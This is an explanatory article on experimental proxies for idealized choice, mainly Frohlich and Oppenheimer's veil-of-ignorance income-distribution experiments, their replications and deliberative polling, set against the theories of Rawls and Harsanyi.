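# Empirical proxies for idealized choice: veil-of-ignorance experiments and deliberative polling

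## What is idealized choice, and how could anyone measure it?

An idealized choice is what a person or group would choose under specified better conditions, such as impartiality or full information. Moral and political philosophers appeal to idealized choices when they distrust the choices people actually make. People can usually tell which policies would suit them but often know little about how those policies work, and both facts affect their preferences. Philosophers therefore describe better conditions and argue about what people would choose under them, rather than counting current preferences.

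A simple example is two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other picks first. The picker will take the larger piece, so the cutter has every reason to cut evenly, and neither child has to be generous. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) use this example in *Choosing Justice* to show that some problems of fairness have a procedural solution that nearly everyone accepts. They add that the procedure stops working when the size of the cake depends on the work of the people who will eat it, as is roughly the case in an economy.

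Theories of justice need a more elaborate procedure, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer set out the argument that several of them share. Slightly simplified, it runs:

- Any principle that everyone would accept under conditions C is a valid principle of justice.
- Under conditions C, everyone would accept principle P.
- Therefore P is a valid principle of justice.

The first premise is a moral claim about why C should carry authority. The second looks like a prediction about behaviour, but nobody has ever observed that behaviour. Most of the work and disagreement is about what C is and what would follow from it.

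### Choosing without knowing who you are

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) gives the best-known description of C. Rawls imagines parties who must agree, once and for all, on principles of justice for their society, and he calls this situation the original position. The parties choose behind a veil of ignorance, so they don't know which position they will occupy. Rawls observes that a man who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would most likely propose the opposite. If neither man knows his wealth, neither can fit the principle to his own case.

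Rawls's veil hides much more than income. The parties do not know their class, talents, intelligence or idea of a good life, or their own psychology, including how much they dislike risk. They also do not know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They do know the general facts of economics and psychology, and that goods are moderately scarce. They assume that they want more rather than less of what Rawls calls primary social goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful whatever their plans turn out to be. They then compare traditional conceptions of justice from a list, two at a time, until all agree that one is best.

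Rawls predicts that the parties would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, fair equality of opportunity, and the difference principle, which requires inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. He expects them to reject the compromises on their list of options, such as a rule that maximizes average utility while maintaining a social minimum.

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in two papers of the 1950s and had reached a different answer. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, restates the model in order to attack Rawls. A person compares two social systems for a society of n members, on the assumption of an equal chance, 1/n, of taking the place of each member. The person then picks the system with the higher expected utility, where utility measures how much importance people attach to what they get. If u₁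 is the utility of the person in position 1, u₂ that of the person in position 2, and so on, the expected utility of a system is

(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ,

which is simply the average utility of its members. The equal-chance chooser therefore always prefers the system with the higher average.

Two income patterns from the booklets that Frohlich and Oppenheimer gave their experimental subjects show how far apart the predictions can be. In the first, households in five income classes receive $32,000, $27,000, $24,000, $13,000 and $12,000 a year. In the second, they receive $21,000, $20,000, $19,000, $16,000 and $15,000. Applied to income, the difference principle selects the second pattern, because its poorest class gets $15,000 rather than $12,000. But if the classes are equally large, the first pattern has the higher average, $21,600 against $18,200.

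Average income is an imperfect measure of average utility, since an extra dollar usually matters more to someone with less money. Whether correcting for this changes the result depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If the value is inversely proportional to income, so that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the money, the unequal pattern still has the higher average utility. If it is inversely proportional to the cube of income, so that the dollar is worth an eighth as much, the flatter pattern has the higher average utility, and an equal-chance chooser would agree with Rawls's parties about this pair.

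Harsanyi traces the difference principle's focus on the worst off to maximin, the rule that judges each option by its worst possible outcome, and argues that maximin is a foolish rule. Suppose someone in New York must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a crash, so maximin forbids the flight however small that risk is. Rawls objects to assuming that the parties have an equal chance, 1/n, of landing in each place, because they have no evidence about where they will land and he does not want them to rest so grave a choice on unsupported probabilities. Harsanyi answers that maximin doesn't avoid probabilities, since someone who uses it is in effect acting as if the worst place were almost certain. He also offers a purely moral reading of the equal chances, as a demand to give everyone's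 interests the same weight. On that reading, 1/n is not an estimate, so lack of evidence is no objection to it.

The two veils also differ in how much they hide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls the utilitarian veil "thin" because Harsanyi's chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances, just not which person he or she is. Rawls's "thick" veil hides the desires too, because he thinks people form them under existing institutions, which may be unjust. For example, a segregated society breeds racial prejudice, and a procedure that gave prejudiced preferences equal weight would carry that injustice into the principles chosen.

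### Choosing with more knowledge

A different family of theories appeals to extrapolated volition, which is what a person or humanity would want if they knew more, thought longer and developed further in ways they endorse. The best-known version comes from Yudkowsky (2004), who suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should begin by acting on humankind's extrapolated wishes, so far as those wishes agree with one another.

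Yudkowsky introduces the idea with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but in a plain sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for that sense. Here the better-informed Fred knows just one fact that the actual Fred doesn't. In harder cases, Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and it is less obvious that the person he became would still be a good guide to what Fred wants.

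Rawls also uses this idea in his account of a person's good. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he defines it as the plan of life the person would choose with full knowledge of their circumstances, capacities and interests. When the question is what is fair among many people, he instead takes knowledge away from the choosers.

These operations correct different faults, partiality and ignorance of fact. In a vote on a new tax, voters behind a veil would not know whether they will have to pay it, so they could not favour themselves, but they might still be wrong about what the tax would do to employment. Without the veil, good evidence and time to study it might correct that mistake, but rich voters would also learn more exactly what the tax would cost them and could still favour themselves. Approximating these ideals with real people therefore requires one kind of procedure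 for the veil and another for extrapolation.

Rawls's parties don't know particular facts about themselves, but they know every relevant general fact about society. A full imitation of the original position would therefore have to supply the general facts as well as withhold the particular ones. Frohlich and Oppenheimer point out that social scientists don't agree on what those general facts are, and they think that Rawls and Harsanyi each relied on unstated assumptions instead.

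### From thought experiment to proxy

An empirical proxy is a real procedure whose result someone treats as evidence of what an idealized choice would be. One reason to want such a proxy is that Rawls and Harsanyi both reason carefully from closely related devices, yet disagree about what people would choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer attribute this to the method, in which a single philosopher has to guess how people with very different lives would weigh their interests in discussion, and tends to rely on personal intuition where the answer is unclear. They cite the philosopher R. M. Hare's complaint that the parties in the original position are copies of Rawls himself with a veil over their heads, so it is no surprise if they reach conclusions he can accept.

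Frohlich and Oppenheimer's remedy is to replace the ideal conditions C with experimental approximations, C*. If real groups unanimously accept a principle under C*, it gains a claim to be a valid principle of justice. If a principle finds no substantial support there, others may presume that it is not valid. Frohlich and Oppenheimer concede that these inferences have big loopholes, since a principle might fare better under some other approximation. They compare the method with physics, where researchers test a law stated for a perfect vacuum in imperfect ones and expect its predictions to improve as conditions approach the ideal. The comparison helps only up to a point, because physicists have a theory of air resistance that tells them in which direction the remaining air will shift a result, and nobody has an equally good theory of how a student playing for a few dollars differs from a party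 in the original position.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer approximate the veil of ignorance by having groups of five university students choose a rule for distributing income before they know their own income class. "Maximize the lowest income" represents the difference principle, and "maximize the average income" represents Harsanyi's average utility. Two mixed rules come from Rawls's own list of alternatives. A floor constraint maximizes average income after guaranteeing everyone a stated minimum, and a range constraint maximizes average income while capping the gap between richest and poorest. The students discuss the rules, and may propose others, until they are ready to vote by secret ballot. The group adopts a rule only if all five agree. A random draw, which the students know about in advance, then assigns each of them an income class that determines how much real money they take home.

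The proxy for informed opinion is the deliberative poll, a survey method that James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, conceived in 1988. Researchers survey a random sample, bring its members together for balanced briefings, moderated small-group discussions and questions to competing experts, and then ask the original questions again. Fishkin wanted to address what social scientists call rational ignorance. Ordinary citizens have little reason to study the trade-offs in energy policy, for example, so a conventional poll records their impressions of headlines. Organizers have run deliberative polls more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling*. Stanford says the changes in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. This is again a claim about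 a choice that most of the public never makes. The procedure has no veil of ignorance, so participants may know quite well how a policy would affect them, whereas the students cannot know which income class they will draw.

### From a result to a principle

The inference from "these people chose rule P" to "rule P is just" depends on three questions that are easy to overlook: what people chose, whether the setting approximated the ideal, and whether the ideal choice matters morally.

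These studies record what people chose, and other researchers can check the results by repeating the procedure. For example, most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups settled on a floor constraint, which is a fact about those groups whatever one thinks of Rawls.

It is harder to judge whether the setting came close to the ideal, partly because the answer depends on whose ideal is used. Frohlich and Oppenheimer accept that the stakes in their experiments are far smaller than a person's life chances, and that their students don't know which income class they will draw but otherwise know as much about themselves as usual. In *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, a philosophical study of such tests, Paulo and Pölzler (2020) add that income has to stand in for all the primary goods, including those that have no price, such as the social bases of self-respect. They also note that experimenters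 often ask participants which rule they themselves prefer, whereas Rawls asks what rational representatives of free and equal persons would choose.

Unlike people behind Rawls's veil, the students know how cautious they are. The experiment looks closer to Harsanyi's model, because a random draw gives each student a real chance of landing in a different position. But Harsanyi also requires choosers to imagine having the tastes and attitudes of the person whose place they take, and drawing a slip of paper with an income on it doesn't make students do that. Deliberative polls raise a similar doubt, because a weekend of briefing and discussion leaves participants far from fully informed.

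Even an excellent approximation would leave open why anyone should care what people choose under such conditions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, because nobody made it. Rawls replies that the agreement's authority comes from the conditions, which combine restrictions on arguments about justice that we already accept or that reflection could persuade us to accept. If he is right, an agreement among five students gains no moral force from having actually been made, and matters only as a clue to what the conditions imply.

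Rawls also denies that he is making a psychological forecast. He would like to deduce the choice of principles from the description of the original position, in a kind of "moral geometry", and an experiment with students cannot refute a deduction. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that they are interested in the physics of morals. But Rawls concedes that his own reasoning falls far short of the geometrical ideal and is highly intuitive throughout. This makes experiments relevant, because other people may not share his intuitions. Paulo and Pölzler conclude that if people behind a close approximation of the veil did not agree on Rawls's principles, his appeal to the veil would lose support, though the principles might still be justified on other grounds.

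## What did groups choose behind Frohlich and Oppenheimer's veil?

Rawls's argument implies that people who choose behind the veil will all agree on one principle of distribution, and that it will be the difference principle. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested both predictions with groups of students. The groups did reach agreement, but most chose a floor constraint instead of the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer then varied the procedure and added sites. Their 1992 results cover 98 experiments, each with one group of five, at the University of Manitoba in Canada, the University of Maryland and Florida State University in the United States, and Warsaw University in Poland. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991), in *Principles of Distributive Justice*, also reported on the Polish sessions.

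### The individual stage

The experimenters recruited five students from university classes and sat each at a separate desk with a booklet. The standard booklet began with a remark that lifetime income depends partly on genetic and social accidents, and that societies can deal with these inequities and risks by redistributing income. It then briefly described the four rules. Each student ranked the rules and marked on a five-point scale how sure they were of the ranking.

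The students then worked through an example, read a fuller explanation and took a short test. For instance, they had to find the floor and range of several income patterns and work out which pattern each rule would select. Anyone who failed took a second version, and nobody could go on without passing. The students then ranked the rules again.

The students then did four practice rounds for small amounts of money. In each round, a student looked at a new set of income patterns and chose a rule, which picked out one of the patterns. The student then drew a chit from a bag with an income class on it. The experimenters paid $1 for every $10,000 of income, so a student with an income of $13,000 earned $1.30. The chit also listed what the same draw would have paid under other rules. One sample chit, for the lowest class, listed $1.30 under the rule that maximized the floor and $0.60 under the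 rule that maximized the average. After the fourth round, the students ranked the rules a third time.

### What each rule selects

The booklet's worked example had four possible patterns of yearly household income. The class shares below come from the booklet's explanation of how to calculate the averages.

| Income class | Share of households | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 | Pattern 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
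| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |
| Range | | $20,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 | $6,000 |

The average weights each income by the share of households that receive it. For pattern 3 this gives

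0.05 × 31,000 + 0.10 × 24,000 + 0.50 × 21,000 + 0.25 × 16,000 + 0.10 × 14,000 = 19,850.

The previous section compared patterns 1 and 4 and assumed equally large classes. Equal classes would change the averages here but not their order, so each rule would still select the same pattern.

As before, maximizing the lowest income selects pattern 4 and maximizing the average selects pattern 1. A floor constraint eliminates every pattern whose lowest income is below the floor, then selects the one with the highest average among the rest. A floor of $13,000 eliminates pattern 1 and selects pattern 3. Raising the floor to $14,000 also eliminates pattern 2 but still selects pattern 3.

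A range constraint works the same way, except that it rules out patterns with too large a gap between top and bottom. A limit of $17,000 removes pattern 1 and selects pattern 3. A limit of $15,000 also removes pattern 3 and selects pattern 2. Pattern 2 has a lower average than pattern 3 and pays the poorest class $1,000 less, and only the medium-low class does better under it.

The example also shows that a vote for a floor constraint means little until someone specifies the floor. Any floor up to $12,000 leaves all four patterns available and selects pattern 1, as average maximization does. Any floor above $14,000 and up to $15,000 selects pattern 4, as the difference principle does. The floor constraint is therefore a family of rules, ranging from Harsanyi's stand-in to Rawls's. One student warned that a floor set too high was "kind of like maximizing the floor".

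The practice rounds may have made the difference principle look expensive. In one round, the pattern with the highest floor guaranteed $13,000 and had an average of $14,800, while another pattern guaranteed $12,500 and had an average of $19,200. A student who maximized the floor gave up $4,400 on average to gain $500 at the bottom. In another round, raising the floor from $13,000 to $14,000 cost only $850 on average. Frohlich and Oppenheimer list their way of illustrating the rules among the possible flaws in the design, but they point out that groups chose similarly in later sessions without these practice rounds, where students earned their income by correcting spelling mistakes.

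### Discussion and vote

After practising alone, the five students had to choose one rule together, knowing that the stakes would be much higher. The rule would apply to a large set of income patterns that they had not seen and that might not resemble the practice ones. They therefore could not pick the rule that happened to do best on a particular table.

The students had to talk for at least five minutes, and on average they took about twenty-five. They could propose their own rules, as long as a rule named no individual and could pick a pattern from any set. Strict equality was not allowed, because a set might contain no equal pattern, but "minimize the range" was. The discussion ended only when all five agreed, by secret ballot, to end it. They then voted on the rules two at a time, again in secret. To win, a rule needed all five votes against every rival. If no rule won, any member could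 reopen the discussion.

The penalty for failing to agree was mild. The experimenters would pick a pattern at random from the whole set and then assign the students to income classes as usual. The students would still get paid, and might even do well, but they would have no say over the pattern. Frohlich and Oppenheimer were surprised that groups agreed so readily with so little to gain. The mild penalty also makes the agreements somewhat more informative, because a student who strongly objected to a rule could hold out without risking much.

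After the vote and the draw, the students filled in a questionnaire about their backgrounds and opinions and ranked the rules one last time.

### What the groups chose

In ten of the 98 experiments, the experimenters imposed a rule instead of letting the group choose one. That leaves 88 groups, of which 81 adopted a rule:

- 63 groups, or 78%, chose a floor constraint.
- Ten maximized the average income.
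- Seven chose a range constraint.
- One maximized the lowest income.

The count for floor constraints includes three groups that combined a floor with a limit on the range. Five of the 88 groups decided by majority vote, and the other 83 needed unanimity.

The seven groups that failed to agree were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters had inadvertently shortened the procedure by asking students to stop and vote after five minutes and ending the session at the first deadlock. Every North American group that needed unanimity reached it. Some of the Polish groups might also have agreed with more time, but we can't know how many.

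The Polish groups that did agree mostly chose the same principle as the North American groups. Frohlich and Oppenheimer compare sessions run under the standard conditions. In these, nine Polish groups chose a floor constraint, two a range constraint and one the highest average, while fourteen North American groups chose a floor constraint. The difference is not statistically significant. Lissowski and colleagues found the same order in individual students' rankings, with the floor constraint highest and the difference principle lowest. Poland was then under a communist government, yet its students did not prefer the more egalitarian rules.

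The countries did differ over how high the floor should be.

| Site | Groups that set a dollar floor | Mean floor | Median floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 |
| Warsaw | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 |

Two more groups in Maryland tied the floor to the average income instead of naming a figure. The three North American means are all a little above $10,000, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat as a rough poverty line. The Polish mean is nearly twice as high. Individual groups' floors ranged from $2,000 to $24,000.

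Rawls objected to mixed rules partly because he did not see how the parties could agree on the level of the minimum. The experiments only partly support this objection, since groups of five nearly always agreed on a figure, but the figures varied widely between groups. If the veil is supposed to lead everyone to the same complete principle, these results do not show that it does, because a society that guarantees $2,000 is very different from one that guarantees $24,000.

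### Higher stakes, losses and no talk of justice

Frohlich and Oppenheimer changed the procedure in several ways to test whether small stakes or the wording of the booklet explained the popularity of the floor constraint.

In one version, Frohlich and Oppenheimer made the lowest incomes lower and the highest incomes higher in the practice distributions. A worse outcome at the bottom should make people focus on it more, so if Rawls was right about how people reason behind the veil, more of them should want the lowest income to be as high as possible.

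In another version, they gave each student a $40 credit before the group discussion, wrote it on the student's pay sheet, and explained that the group's rule would determine how much of it each person lost. The possible final payments were the same as before. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found that people react more strongly to losses than to gains, so Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected this version, too, to draw attention to the worst outcome. They also ran sessions that combined the losses with the wider income differences.

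Another version addressed the worry that students were trying to please the experimenters by sounding fair. Its booklet omitted all references to justice, used "rules" instead of "principles", and replaced the opening remarks about luck and inequality with a sentence about dividing monetary gains or losses among committee members.

| Version | Groups that chose a rule | Floor constraint | Highest average | Range constraint | Highest floor |
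|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Losses from a $40 credit | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider income differences | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wider differences and losses | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No mention of justice | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Earned income | 18 | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Groups chose the floor constraint most often in every version. None of the 30 groups that faced losses, wider income differences or both chose the difference principle, although these versions should have favoured it. The losses may even have had the opposite effect. Six of the 22 groups that faced losses chose to maximize average income, compared with two of the 35 groups that faced gains under the standard or the wider income differences. This comparison is rough because the experimenters did not run every version at every site.

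The six groups that never read about justice show that students could choose a floor constraint without any prompting about fairness. Two of the six maximized the average instead, but the sample is too small to tell whether the change of wording made that choice more likely.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tested whether these changes affected the level of the floor and found no statistically significant effect. Most of their comparisons had only three to seven groups on each side, so they could have missed a sizeable effect. All of the variants also stayed within a laboratory budget. The result held under moderate changes in how the stakes looked, but the experiments don't show what people would choose if the draw determined their income for life.

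### The students' reasons

Recordings of the discussions show that students in nearly every group wanted to keep people from falling below some minimum. One said that if the floor was too low "a lot of people are going to be starving". Others thought that people without enough food or schooling would never escape poverty, or that extreme poverty would lead to crime and raise everyone's costs.

Students who opposed a high income floor usually argued that people would stop working. Some students also thought that high earners were entitled to what they made, and a number of groups tried to distinguish people who could not support themselves from people who would not. Groups disliked a range constraint because it would limit how much anyone could earn. A floor without a ceiling let them help the poor and keep the chance of becoming rich. One student wanted to be rich, but without "the feeling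 that there are people hungry".

The arguments about work are a little odd, because in most versions of the experiment nobody worked for the money at stake. The patterns were fixed and a random draw decided who got what, so a high floor could not have made anyone lazy, and arguments about incentives only made sense if they were about a real society. The experimenters encouraged such arguments by asking students, in the booklet, to think of the dollar figures as annual family incomes in a democratic society of moderate scarcity. This makes the discussions more relevant to Rawls, whose parties also choose rules for a society and use general facts about how people behave. But the students relied on what they already believed about work and welfare, and different beliefs might have led them to a different rule.

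One of the exceptions was a group that maximized the average. A student there argued for what was best for society as a whole and explained, "I'm looking at it as if I'm some kind of god." Another member replied that he should imagine landing in any of the positions, but the first student refused and won the group over. One of them remarked, "I just hope to hell I don't find myself on the bottom." The students disagreed about what it means to be impartial, and agreeing on a rule did not settle that.

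Another group, in the sessions with paid work, voted unanimously for a range of zero, so that everyone would take home the same amount for the afternoon. Its members reasoned that five people in a room could trust one another to make an effort, but said they would never choose such a rule for fifty million people.

### How far the procedure changed their minds

In the first ranking, before the test, the practice draws or any discussion, 57% of the students with complete data put the floor constraint first. Another 20% put the highest average first, 13% a range constraint and 10% the highest floor. If students with these preferences had joined groups at random, about 63% of the groups would have started discussion with a majority for the floor constraint.

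The experiment may therefore have mainly recorded opinions the students already held. Frohlich and Oppenheimer respond by showing that many students changed their minds. Between the first ranking and the group discussion, 29% switched to a different favourite, though the floor constraint gained only one supporter overall. During the discussion and vote, another 23% switched. This time the floor constraint gained many supporters, and afterwards 70% of the students ranked it first. Support for the highest floor had fallen to 4%. The students also became surer of their rankings.

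In the ten experiments where the experimenters imposed a floor of $9,900 without discussion, half of the students ranked the floor constraint first beforehand, and the same share did afterwards. So the extra support seems to come from discussing and choosing a rule, although Frohlich and Oppenheimer acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the discussion from that of the choice.

The reason discussion had this effect is less clear. Impartial reasoning would explain it, but so would pressure to join the majority when everyone has to agree. All five members personally ranked the winning rule first in only 20 of the 76 groups that reached a unanimous decision. Unanimity therefore often meant that some members had accepted a compromise, which is weaker than five people independently reaching the same conclusion.

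### Did background decide the outcome?

The students knew who they were, and this sometimes showed in what they said. One announced, "I'm planning to be making a hell of a lot of money." If wealthy or conservative students had steered their groups towards one rule, and poorer or more left-wing students had steered theirs towards another, the random draw would have failed to make them impartial.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer used the questionnaires to look for a link between students' backgrounds and their groups' choices. They first checked that the students differed enough for a link to appear. The Polish students were about two years older than the North Americans, cared much less about earning money from the experiment, and were more favourable to redistribution. The experimenters then used a statistical model to predict each group's choice from its members' backgrounds, and found that no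 background characteristic improved the prediction.

That is reassuring, but only 18 of the 81 groups chose anything other than a floor constraint, and with so few exceptions the model could easily have missed a modest effect of background. In the first rankings, students who were sympathetic to the Republican Party tended to give more support to the highest average (a correlation of 0.21), and students who favoured redistribution tended to give it less (−0.29). But the best combinations of background characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in initial support for either of the two leading rules, and even less later in the experiment.

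Attitudes mattered far more to the level of the floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer scored each student's support for redistribution from four questions, such as whether relative equality of wealth is a good thing. Groups with higher average scores set higher floors, and the average score alone accounted for about 44% of the variation in floors. Adding the site of the experiment raised the figure to 57%. Frohlich and Oppenheimer don't think this threatens their result, because they regard the floor as a matter for bargaining after the group has agreed on the principle. But the veil should make bargaining unnecessary. Students who knew nothing about their future income class still knew their own politics, and in these experiments that affected how much the poorest would get.

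## Does the result hold with other people, group rules and options?

Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose to guarantee a minimum income and then maximize the average. That result might depend on the students they recruited, the requirement that all five agree, or the rules they offered. Later experimenters changed each of these. Participants usually still favored a guaranteed minimum, but its level and the priority they gave to the worst-off varied a good deal.

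### Repeating the experiment elsewhere

Jackson and Hill (1995), in *A Fair Share*, tested Rawls's theory on university students to compare the results with those from the United States and Poland. Their students agreed on rules of distribution but gave little support to the difference principle, which maximizes the position of the worst-off. Bond and Park (1991) had run a similar test in South Korea and the United States. Dela Cruz-Doña and Martina (2000), in *Diverse Groups Agreeing on a System of Justice in Distribution*, tested whether mixed groups in the Philippines could agree, unanimously or nearly so, on how to redistribute what their members had. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, list all three among the experiments with unanimous voting and conclude that, overall, experiments behind a veil have not supported the difference principle.

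Two other projects changed the procedure more. In *The Deliberative Justice Project*, the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg varied the voting rule and the number of women in each group. In *Choosing Inequality*, Wolf and Lenger (2013) had German students vote twice, and the students inherited most of their second-round income from the first round.

| Experimenters | Participants | Voting rule | Result |
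|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Park | Groups in South Korea and the United States | Unanimity | Difference principle not supported |
| Jackson and Hill | University students | Unanimity | Agreement, with little support for the difference principle |
| dela Cruz-Doña and Martina | Mixed groups in the Philippines | Unanimity | Difference principle not supported |
| Karpowitz and Mendelberg | 470 people in groups of five at two US sites | Majority or unanimity | Floors from $0 to $50,000, with a mean of $27,074 |
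| Wolf and Lenger | 34 students in three groups in Freiburg | Majority | Equal incomes first, then the most unequal scheme |

The three experiments with unanimous voting mainly support the negative half of the original finding. Groups of this kind probably seldom choose the difference principle, but it doesn't follow that they all prefer a floor constraint, since they could choose one of several other rules.

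### Changing who is in the room

Karpowitz and Mendelberg recruited students and other residents around a small university in the north-east of the United States and a large one in the west. Participants were 18 to 78 years old, and nobody who already knew another participant could take part. They randomly assigned one of six gender compositions, from no women to five, to each scheduled day. Before each session they rolled a die to decide between majority rule and unanimity. This gave twelve kinds of group, and the analysis included about eight of each.

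The sessions otherwise closely followed Frohlich and Oppenheimer's version with earned income, in which the group's rule redistributed members' earnings from correcting spelling mistakes. Participants didn't know beforehand what the task would be, so they couldn't be sure whether they would end up rich or poor. This is a thinner veil than a random draw, because a person who is good at most tasks can reasonably expect to do well at an unknown one.

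Karpowitz and Mendelberg also changed two of the options. "Maximize the floor income" now meant taxing higher incomes until everyone had at least 80% of the group's average. In a group that earned $40,000 on average, nobody would get less than $32,000. They also replaced average maximization with "no taxes or redistribution". The handbook described this rule as the best way to preserve incentives and so raise the average, but also summed it up as "I keep what I earn". Someone could therefore vote for it because they believed people are entitled to their earnings, even if they didn't care about the average.

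The 80% rule is also an imperfect stand-in for Rawls's difference principle, which requires whichever arrangement leaves the poorest with the most. A floor of 80% of the average could be too low or too high for that. If people worked equally hard whatever the tax, the highest possible floor would be 100% of the average, with everyone paid the same. If high taxes made people work much less, the poorest might do better with a smaller share of a larger total.

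In one recorded discussion, a woman preferred a floor constraint because people earning below the 80% mark would get 80% whatever they did, and so would have little reason to work. A man replied that a rich person's "fifth or sixth helicopter" adds little to quality of life, while extra income makes a large difference to someone poor. He was defending the rule that represents Rawls, but he argued from diminishing returns, a standard utilitarian reason for redistribution. A vote for a principle is therefore weak evidence that the voter accepts the philosopher's reasons for it.

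Few members favoured the extreme options even before the discussion. In the 64 groups with both men and women, about 10% of members initially ranked maximizing the floor first, and about 15% ranked no redistribution first. The remaining members, roughly three-quarters, preferred a floor or range constraint. Across all 94 groups, 58% of members had initially favoured the principle their group later chose.

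The groups differed more over how much to guarantee. *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, which draws on the same sessions, gives a mean floor of $27,074 and a standard deviation of $8,287. The table below shows the paper's estimates of how much the floor differed when women, or people who called themselves liberal, made up a majority of the group. It covers only groups with both men and women.

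| Majority in the group | Effect under majority rule | Effect under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +$3,578 | +$87 |
| Liberals | +$42 | +$8,296 |

Under majority rule, groups with more women than men guaranteed the poor about $3,600 more, but under unanimity the number of women made almost no difference. The voting rule alone mattered less for a group with neither a female nor a liberal majority. The predicted floor for such a group at the baseline site was $20,247 under majority rule and $21,956 under unanimity.

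How much women spoke may explain why their number mattered only under majority rule. In groups with only one or two women, those women spoke for about 1.6 minutes longer under unanimity than under majority rule, a large difference given that the average participant spoke for less than four minutes. A majority can ignore a minority that it can outvote, but under unanimity it needs every member's consent. Women also talked more about children, families and the poor when the group included more women under majority rule, while under unanimity their number made little difference.

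The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive. The $3,578 effect has a standard error of $2,050 and reaches the usual 5% threshold only with a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. The gap between $3,578 and $87 is only about one standard error, so the voting rule may not have changed the effect of having more women. The $8,296 effect of a liberal majority has stronger statistical support. But Karpowitz and Mendelberg did not assign liberals to groups at random, so something else about those groups might explain their higher floors.

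### What this means for a proxy

The original experiments had already shown that students' politics influenced their choices behind the veil, and gender may do so too. Wolf and Lenger point out that people who knew nothing that distinguished them from one another would all reason alike, so if one agreed, everyone would. It would then not matter who was in the group or which voting rule it used.

An experimenter could respond by sampling a whole population and averaging over many groups, so that one unusual group couldn't decide the result. But the average would estimate only what Americans, for example, would choose in this setting. People in another country might choose differently, as the high Polish floors suggest. Rawls and Harsanyi were both making claims about what any rational person would choose. A population average might still be useful for setting policy in that population, but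 it would be a proxy for a different idealized choice from theirs.

Sampling also doesn't settle which voting rule to use. Requiring unanimity is no problem for Rawls's parties, but among real people it gives a stubborn member a veto. Majority rule avoids that but lets the largest faction get its way. If the estimates for liberal majorities are right, the choice of rule could change the income floor by thousands of dollars, and the experimenter would need a moral argument for that choice.

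The proxy is more informative about conclusions that hold when the group's members and voting rule change. Most of the 94 groups must have guaranteed a substantial minimum, given the mean and spread of the floors, and this is reasonable evidence that people in this setting want one.

### Adding opportunity to the choice

Rawls ranks the difference principle below fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people with similar talent and motivation have similar prospects, whatever class they were born into. The ranking is strict, or lexical, which means the lower principle matters only when the options do equally well by the higher one, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same.

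Frohlich and Oppenheimer did not include opportunity among the principles they offered participants. In *Decisions behind the veil* (2018), the philosopher Justin Bruner added it and designed an experiment that could detect a strict ranking. Participants widely supported both utilitarianism and fair equality of opportunity, but they ranked utilitarianism strictly first. People with that ranking would choose whichever arrangement produced the greater total benefit and use opportunity only to break ties. Rawls reverses this order and does not allow a society to give up fair opportunity for a greater total benefit.

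Bruner's result fits poorly with Rawls's view and with the earlier group experiments, in which only ten of 81 groups maximized the average. Bruner studied individuals and gave them different alternatives, and either change might explain the difference. The earlier experiments alone aren't enough to conclude that people reject Harsanyi's rule.

Teng and colleagues included opportunity in another way. They argue that Rawls's parties protect the worst-off because losing a primary good, such as education, can ruin a person's later prospects, and that losing a small cash payment cannot. So they designed an experiment in which a bad result in the first stage made it harder to earn money in the second.

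Students at National Taiwan University each chose how to split money between two players before learning which player they would be. The most unequal split gave 240 units to one player and nothing to the other. Each step towards equality took 20 units from the richer player and gave 10 to the poorer one, until both had 80. Chance then decided which player's choice counted.

In the second stage, the students earned 30 units for each on-screen slider they moved to its exact midpoint. In practice rounds, they completed 12.7 sliders on average with a numerical scale and 5.6 without it. In the main version, a player needed at least 75 units from the first stage to get the scale, so only the equal split gave it to both players. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose that split. In a control version where everyone got the scale, ten of 70 (14%) did.

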